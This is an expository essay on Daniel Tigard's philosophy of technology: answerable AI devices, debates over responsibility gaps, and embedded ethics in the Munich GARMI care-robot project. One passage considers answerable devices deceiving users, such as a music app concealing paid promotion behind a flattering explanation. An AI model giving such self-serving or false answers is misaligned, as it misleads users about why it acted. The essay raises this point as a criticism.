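The answerability paper takes its problem from Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia*, which Tigard had reviewed in 2020. Danaher argues that a meaningful life requires a significant connection between what people do and what happens to them and around them, and that automation breaks this connection. He was thinking of achievements, such as finishing a marathon. Tigard extends the worry to small tasks that people once did themselves and now do by pressing a button, such as finding their way across town or remembering phone numbers. They often don't know why the device did what it did, and he thinks this ignorance weakens the connection a little further.

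He proposes that some devices, mainly personal assistants and household robots, should be able to recognise when a user wants an answer and give one. He calls this technological answerability. In one of his examples, an elderly woman notices her lights dimming and asks why, and her robotic assistant tells her that she sleeps better when the night-time settings start at 7 p.m. In another, he asks a music app why it played a band he had never heard of. It might reply that he had liked similar music before, or that the record label had paid to reach listeners like him.

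These are answers, which Tigard distinguishes from full explanations. A technical account of how a neural network produced a recommendation would be useless to most listeners. People who ask each other for an answer also often want something other than an explanation. If you ask a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but unhelpful. An apology would be enough, or his telling you that he has a cold.

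The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh agrees that the people whom AI affects are owed answers, but he holds that only humans can give reasons, so humans should answer. Tigard accepts that machines have no reasons in the human sense, but objects that sending the user to a spokesperson loses the direct exchange. He bases this objection on Michael McKenna's model of responsibility as a conversation. Someone acts, the person affected responds, and the one who acted then gives an account, which may be a justification, an excuse or an admission of wrong. Tigard thinks this exchange has value even when the answer is simple.

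Tigard says he is not arguing that designers necessarily should build such devices, and he accepts that the devices could deceive people and leave them even more isolated. To guard against this, he wants the devices' responses to remain noticeably different from human ones.

Deception is a bigger problem for the proposal than those safeguards suggest. Tigard measures an answer largely by whether it satisfies the user, and a false answer can do that. The music app's owner would have a reason to mention the listener's good taste and leave out the record label's money. *Should Care Robots Answer?*, a later article on the same question, holds that answerability is subjective but should also meet an objective standard. Truth would be a good first requirement, since a listener who believes a false answer understands what happened no better than one who got no answer.

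Tigard called his music app "fictitious but conceivable" in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and well before today's AI agents. His arguments from 2020 and 2021 concern learning machines in general, so we can't infer from them how he would judge a particular current model. Tigard (2025) later addressed language models in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, which offers a short guide to calling "bullshit" on ChatGPT and similar systems. He says doing this requires understanding how the systems work and what they produce, and he also asks when it might be a bad idea.

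### How other philosophers have responded

Tigard introduced the term "techno-responsibility gap", though he says no such gap exists. Danaher took the term from him, and others have adopted it. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts respondents into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned and either optimistic or pessimistic about closing them. Tigard belongs to the first group. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI does not cause a gap.

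In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are real and welcome. He names Tigard's article among attempts to plug or dissolve them, though it is not his main target. He argues that people often face choices in which every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Making such a choice is a heavy burden, and Danaher counts it as an advantage that no human has to carry it if a machine makes the choice.

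One reply is that somebody still has to decide to use the machine and tell it what to count, so part of the burden just moves to an earlier decision. Tigard's work on moral distress suggests another reply, that if nobody feels bad about the patient who went without, the hospital has lost a sign that its staff care. Danaher could answer that staff who make these choices every week may burn out, a danger Tigard also takes seriously. Since Danaher welcomes responsibility gaps only in some cases, the two may be closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest.

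Dane Leigh Gogoshin, who also credits Tigard with the term, questions what the gap is supposed to threaten. People who worry about it usually assume that before these machines there were clear culprits whom it was fair and useful to blame, and that our habits of blaming are good. Gogoshin doubts both assumptions. This matters for Tigard because in the Aachen paper he favoured machines that would help preserve those habits. His best reply is that he never defended all of them. He most values the blame people accept for themselves, and a flexible practice can drop its crueller parts. Gogoshin also helps him somewhat by arguing that taking part in these practices requires much less than full human autonomy. But participants must be sensitive to the pain of disapproval and the pleasure of approval, and it is far from clear that a program adjusting to feedback is sensitive to either.

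The remaining critics address the debate as a whole. Kiener (2025) agrees that there is no gap but thinks the difficulty is dealing with an abundance of responsible people. In the case of the missed tumour, the company, the hospital, the radiologist and whoever approved the program might all bear some responsibility. If that is right, there is less reason to look for responsibility in the program. Tigard can accept most of this, since he says there are often good reasons not to excuse humans. He argues for answerable devices because people deal with the devices every day and never meet the developers. Giubilini also focuses on people, suggesting in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of gaps in medical AI reveals what health professionals' responsibilities were like before anyone assessed the tools.

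Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the dispute over responsibility gaps repeats an older one about feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think people are right to resent a wrongdoer because he is already responsible. Others, following one reading of Strawson, think that to be responsible is to be a proper target of such feelings within a shared practice. Tigard's process view is closer to the second position, while Matthias and Sparrow look first for someone with the right knowledge, control or capacity to suffer. Tigard can welcome the diagnosis, since it places the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the machines. But he cannot refute Matthias just by describing how flexible the practice is, because he also needs to show that being responsible depends on the practice.

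## What did his work with engineers in Munich involve?

While Tigard was publishing on who is responsible for what machines do, his main job in Munich was on Responsible Robotics, a project that brought ethicists, social scientists and lawyers together with engineers developing robots for the care of older people. He wrote almost everything he published from the project with co-authors, and he is the first author of only a few of the papers.

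### The project and its robot

The Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) paid for the project, which began in 2020 and formally ended in June 2023. Alena Buyx led it with Ruth Müller, who works on science and technology policy, the roboticist Sami Haddadin, and Iris Eisenberger, a law professor in Austria. According to bidt's *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)*, the team wanted to study a service robot called GARMI and a smart arm prosthesis during their development. It also wanted to produce and test tools and recommendations for later projects. The team's publications are mostly about GARMI.

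GARMI is a humanoid robot meant for tasks such as telemedicine, rehabilitation and emergency assistance. The Geriatronics Initiative, a separate group in Munich, had been working on it since 2018, with 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from engineering and computer science. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe the collaboration from the inside in *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice*. The ethicists and social scientists joined two years after work began, but the engineers were still on their first prototype. They sat in on the engineers' planning meetings, presented their own research there and later taught a course with them. Two of the roboticists could act as go-betweens because they were full members of Responsible Robotics and its grant paid for their time.

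Tigard was a senior research associate and one of the project's ethicists. In a 2021 post on the bidt blog, he and three colleagues wrote that the ethicists were studying how new technology affects human agency and moral responsibility. He left for San Diego before the project ended.

### How embedded ethics works

The team called its method embedded ethics. Eight researchers other than Tigard, including Buyx, Müller and Haddadin, published the first proposal in 2020. In 2022, *BMC Medical Ethics* published a fuller version, *Embedded ethics*, by McLennan, Fiske, Tigard and three others. Other people had already used the name for different things, such as bringing philosophers into computer science courses.

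McLennan and colleagues cite a review that found 84 documents setting out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. But few developers have any training in ethics, and a developer who reads that her product must be "fair" still has to work out what that means for a particular robot. Ethics committees often see a medical AI system only when it reaches clinical trials. If a committee objects to the position of a robot's camera at that stage, the developers may have to redesign the robot.

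McLennan and colleagues would prefer the development team to include one or more ethicists from the planning stage onwards. Their model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years inside Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she went to lab meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-authored papers. A project that cannot afford this can have an outside ethicist join its meetings on a fixed schedule. They reject calling one in only when the developers notice a problem, because developers may miss it. The ethicist could be a sociologist or an anthropologist rather than a philosopher, but needs a basic grasp of machine learning and of the clinic where the product will be used.

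Before work starts, the team agrees on how often to meet, who makes the final decisions and how to handle disagreements. During planning, the ethicist asks what the device is for, who will benefit and who could get hurt. During design and programming, the questions concern, for example, biased training data or how a robot's appearance affects patients. Later the ethicist helps the team deal with ethics boards and regulators. Ideally, the team also publishes the issues it found, its reasoning and any disagreements it could not settle, as far as confidentiality allows.

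The ethicist has to say openly which ethical theory she relies on and why it suits the project. She usually offers several defensible options instead of a ruling, and the lead developer may make the final decision, much as a doctor does after consulting a hospital's ethicist.

### A data recorder for GARMI

If GARMI injured an elderly man's shoulder while guiding his arm through an exercise, the fault might lie with the carer, the doctor who ordered the treatment or a programmer, according to *Responsible Robotics*, an article from Munich's robotics institute, MIRMI. Breuer and colleagues, citing Tigard's papers from 2020 and 2021, write that the team's earlier work concerned the philosophical concept of responsibility. The lawyers then raised the more immediate problem of how to find out what had happened. The team called this "accountability", but in Shoemaker's terms it is closer to answerability.

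The engineers proposed a device that would store data from the robot. Focus groups led by the social scientists persuaded the team that nurses and older users should be able to understand the record too. The recorder therefore came with a visualisation tool that replays the encounter in a virtual scene and shows the forces involved. The team also decided to store as little data as possible, and to encrypt and digitally sign it to prevent snooping and tampering.

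The recorder is the project's best example of ethical work changing a design, though Tigard did not co-write the ten-author paper on it. The basic idea was not new. MIRMI's *The Responsible Robotics & AI consortium project will come to an end* notes that the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka was already using the term "ethical black box" for such a device in 2017. The embedded researchers' more distinctive contribution was the demand that lay people be able to read the record.

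A recording can show how hard the robot's arm pushed, but not whether the programmer should have foreseen it. In the cases that worried Matthias and Sparrow, a recording would only help confirm that everybody had been careful.

### How the engineers pictured nursing

In *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement* (2023), Breuer, Maximilian Braun, Tigard, Buyx and Müller studied how engineers picture healthcare, which they need to do even if they have never worked on a ward. Social scientists use "imaginaries" to mean shared ways of seeing something, in this case healthcare.

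The team interviewed the Geriatronics researchers, watched some of their meetings with care workers, and separately interviewed nurses and nursing scientists. The interviews with the engineers lasted one to two hours each and covered their careers and daily work as well as the robot (Braun, Breuer and colleagues, 2022, *"Embedded Ethics and Social Sciences" in HRI Research*). The interviewers, who were also doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, hoped the engineers would talk to them as peers. Some engineers placed themselves on a "human" side of the project and others on a "robot" side. Many described their research as developing products whose value they had to promote.

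The engineers learned about care by consulting experts and through first-hand experience, such as internships in nursing homes. But most of their contact with care workers was about "acceptance". At a nursing school, for instance, they might show videos from the lab, explain that the robot was nothing to be afraid of and have people operate a robot arm in a simulated examination. They did ask for feedback, but engineers who assume that nurses hesitate out of fear will try to reassure them, and may never hear that the robot is doing the wrong job.

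The embedded researchers criticised this approach and tried others. They showed nursing students real examples from the lab, such as a system for taking blood pressure remotely, and asked how it would fit into their work. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) report in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* that the students, who had no experience with robots, suggested set-ups the research team had not thought of. In a workshop, three roboticists and three nursing experts built models of care robots out of LEGO and discussed the values behind them. Breuer told MIRMI that the nursing researchers were much less averse to technology than people sometimes assume.

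Later focus groups with the general public went less well because participants kept changing the subject from GARMI to superintelligence, or to robots that would replace nurses altogether. This disappointed the roboticists, who wanted design advice, more than the social scientists, who found it interesting.

The study is good evidence of how one group of engineers approached nurses, but weaker evidence that GARMI would have turned out differently if they had pictured nursing differently, since there was no second group to compare them with. Willem and colleagues also acknowledge that people interviewed by a colleague may leave out what they think the colleague already knows, or what they would rather not tell a colleague. Tigard is the third of the study's five authors, and Breuer and colleagues credit the interviews and the criticism to the project's ethicists and social scientists as a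 group.

### Asking companies about ethics

In June 2022 the Geriatronics Initiative invited the team to exhibit at automatica, a robotics and automation trade fair in Munich with 574 exhibitors. Tigard and four colleagues walked around the fair and asked 22 company representatives, "Is there somebody in your company working on ethics?" They published the answers in *AI Ethics and the Automation Industry* (Braun, Tigard and colleagues, 2022). All five contributed equally to collecting and analysing the material, and Braun wrote the first draft.

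Only a few representatives said that nobody did or that they had no idea. The others connected ethics with something their company already had, and the researchers sorted these answers into four levels:

| Level | What representatives had in mind |
| --- | --- |
| Institutional | A department, such as compliance, human resources or public relations |
| Cultural | Good conduct and shared values, often those of the parent company's home country |
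| Inter-company | Standards that larger customers impose on suppliers, for example on child labour |
| Product | Features of the product, such as safety functions or keeping sensor data on the device |

Smaller exhibitors tended to talk about their products. A firm that made a biometric system for unlocking doors, for example, stressed that the data never left the device. Representatives of bigger companies mostly mentioned departments or supply chains. Hardly anyone brought up the debates about regulating AI, and nobody used the categories of "risk" or "impact" prominent in the European Union's draft AI Act. The researchers' booth was the only one at the fair that dealt explicitly with ethics.

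Braun and colleagues call the survey a "non-representative glimpse". They spoke mostly to sales and marketing staff, who may not know what happens elsewhere in their companies, and did not record the conversations. They also introduced themselves as ethics researchers, which probably encouraged people to find something positive to say. What the representatives left out is more reliable evidence, because salespeople usually mention whatever they think will help sell a product. In 2022, they apparently did not think AI ethics would help.

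### Soft impacts and the toolbox

Tigard is the first author of *Embedded Ethics and the "Soft Impacts" of Technology* (2024), written with five colleagues. Soft impacts are the qualitative effects of a technology, which are easy to miss at first. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure remotely, for example, the reading may be just as accurate, but the two lose a few minutes of conversation, which a safety test would not detect.

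The paper's main claim is that attending to such effects benefits developers as well as users, because developers become more sensitive to the social and ethical side of their work. Tigard had been making this point since the 2021 blog post, where he argued that developers must learn to spot problems themselves, even if their team includes an ethicist. One of his examples was an extra component that makes a robot too expensive for most of the people it could help.

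Willem and colleagues give more practical guidance on using the method. Tigard is the twelfth of the paper's fifteen authors. Drawing on seven projects in Munich, they describe nine tools, including stakeholder analyses, interviews, focus groups, workshops and checks for bias. In one project, researchers tested AI models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The models' performance differed between men and women, more so among old patients than young ones, and was particularly poor for old women. A developer who checked for sex and age separately could have missed this.

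They also repeat advice from *Toward best practices in embedded ethics*, a 2023 paper with Tigard as first author. Teams should agree early on what their key terms mean. Ethicists should respect engineers' deadlines and use concrete examples. They should also protect trade secrets, since engineers will not speak openly otherwise.

### Independence, cost and evidence

An ethicist who works inside a team may come to share its views or depend on it for a salary. Responsible Robotics had some protection against this because Bidt's grant went in equal shares to the departments involved, so the ethicists did not need the roboticists' money. But the separation was incomplete. Haddadin helped lead both the robotics institute and the project, and the trade fair survey had support from the Geriatronics Initiative and from a Volkswagen research lab where two of the survey's authors worked. None of this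 shows that anyone withheld criticism, and the team did criticise the engineers' acceptance sessions in print.

The danger is greater in a company. McLennan and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google became a public controversy, and they worry about "ethics washing", in which a firm employs ethicists mainly for show. They say regulation, certification or voluntary measures will sometimes have to support the ethicist. But they also promise that embedded ethicists will not try to govern development, and in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you". These assurances are hard to reconcile with the need for such support unless someone other than the ethicist does the policing.

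In a 2025 article for Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, Tigard told companies that embedded ethics is a competitive advantage and makes their products more likely to be adopted. In 2022, he and his co-authors had also expected the method to help a company's bottom line, but they had insisted on keeping ethics separate from efforts to make products more acceptable or marketable, and had warned ethicists against assuming that technology is the best solution. An argument from profit may get an ethicist hired, but it will not help her if she concludes that the company should drop the product.

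Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post throughout a project, but they admit that many projects, especially in poorer countries, cannot afford it. They advise embedding someone for selected phases and pressing funders for more. Breuer and colleagues found the joint work harder to keep up as their doctorates advanced, because universities mostly reward work within a single discipline.

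It is also unclear how much better the products become. Breuer and colleagues note that little has been written about the effects of such collaborations. They can point to the data recorder, and they report that working on focus groups made the project's own roboticists more open to other people's concerns. But they call this evidence tentative, and those roboticists were already committed members of the team. A better test would compare similar products developed with and without an embedded ethicist, and follow the developers into their next jobs. In their paper on soft impacts, Tigard and his co-authors agree that confirming the benefits would take long-term studies, but they think the prospect of more sensitive developers is enough on its own to encourage wider use in the meantime. That may be enough for a publicly funded pilot, but a small company choosing between an ethicist and another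 safety engineer would have reason to ask for more evidence.
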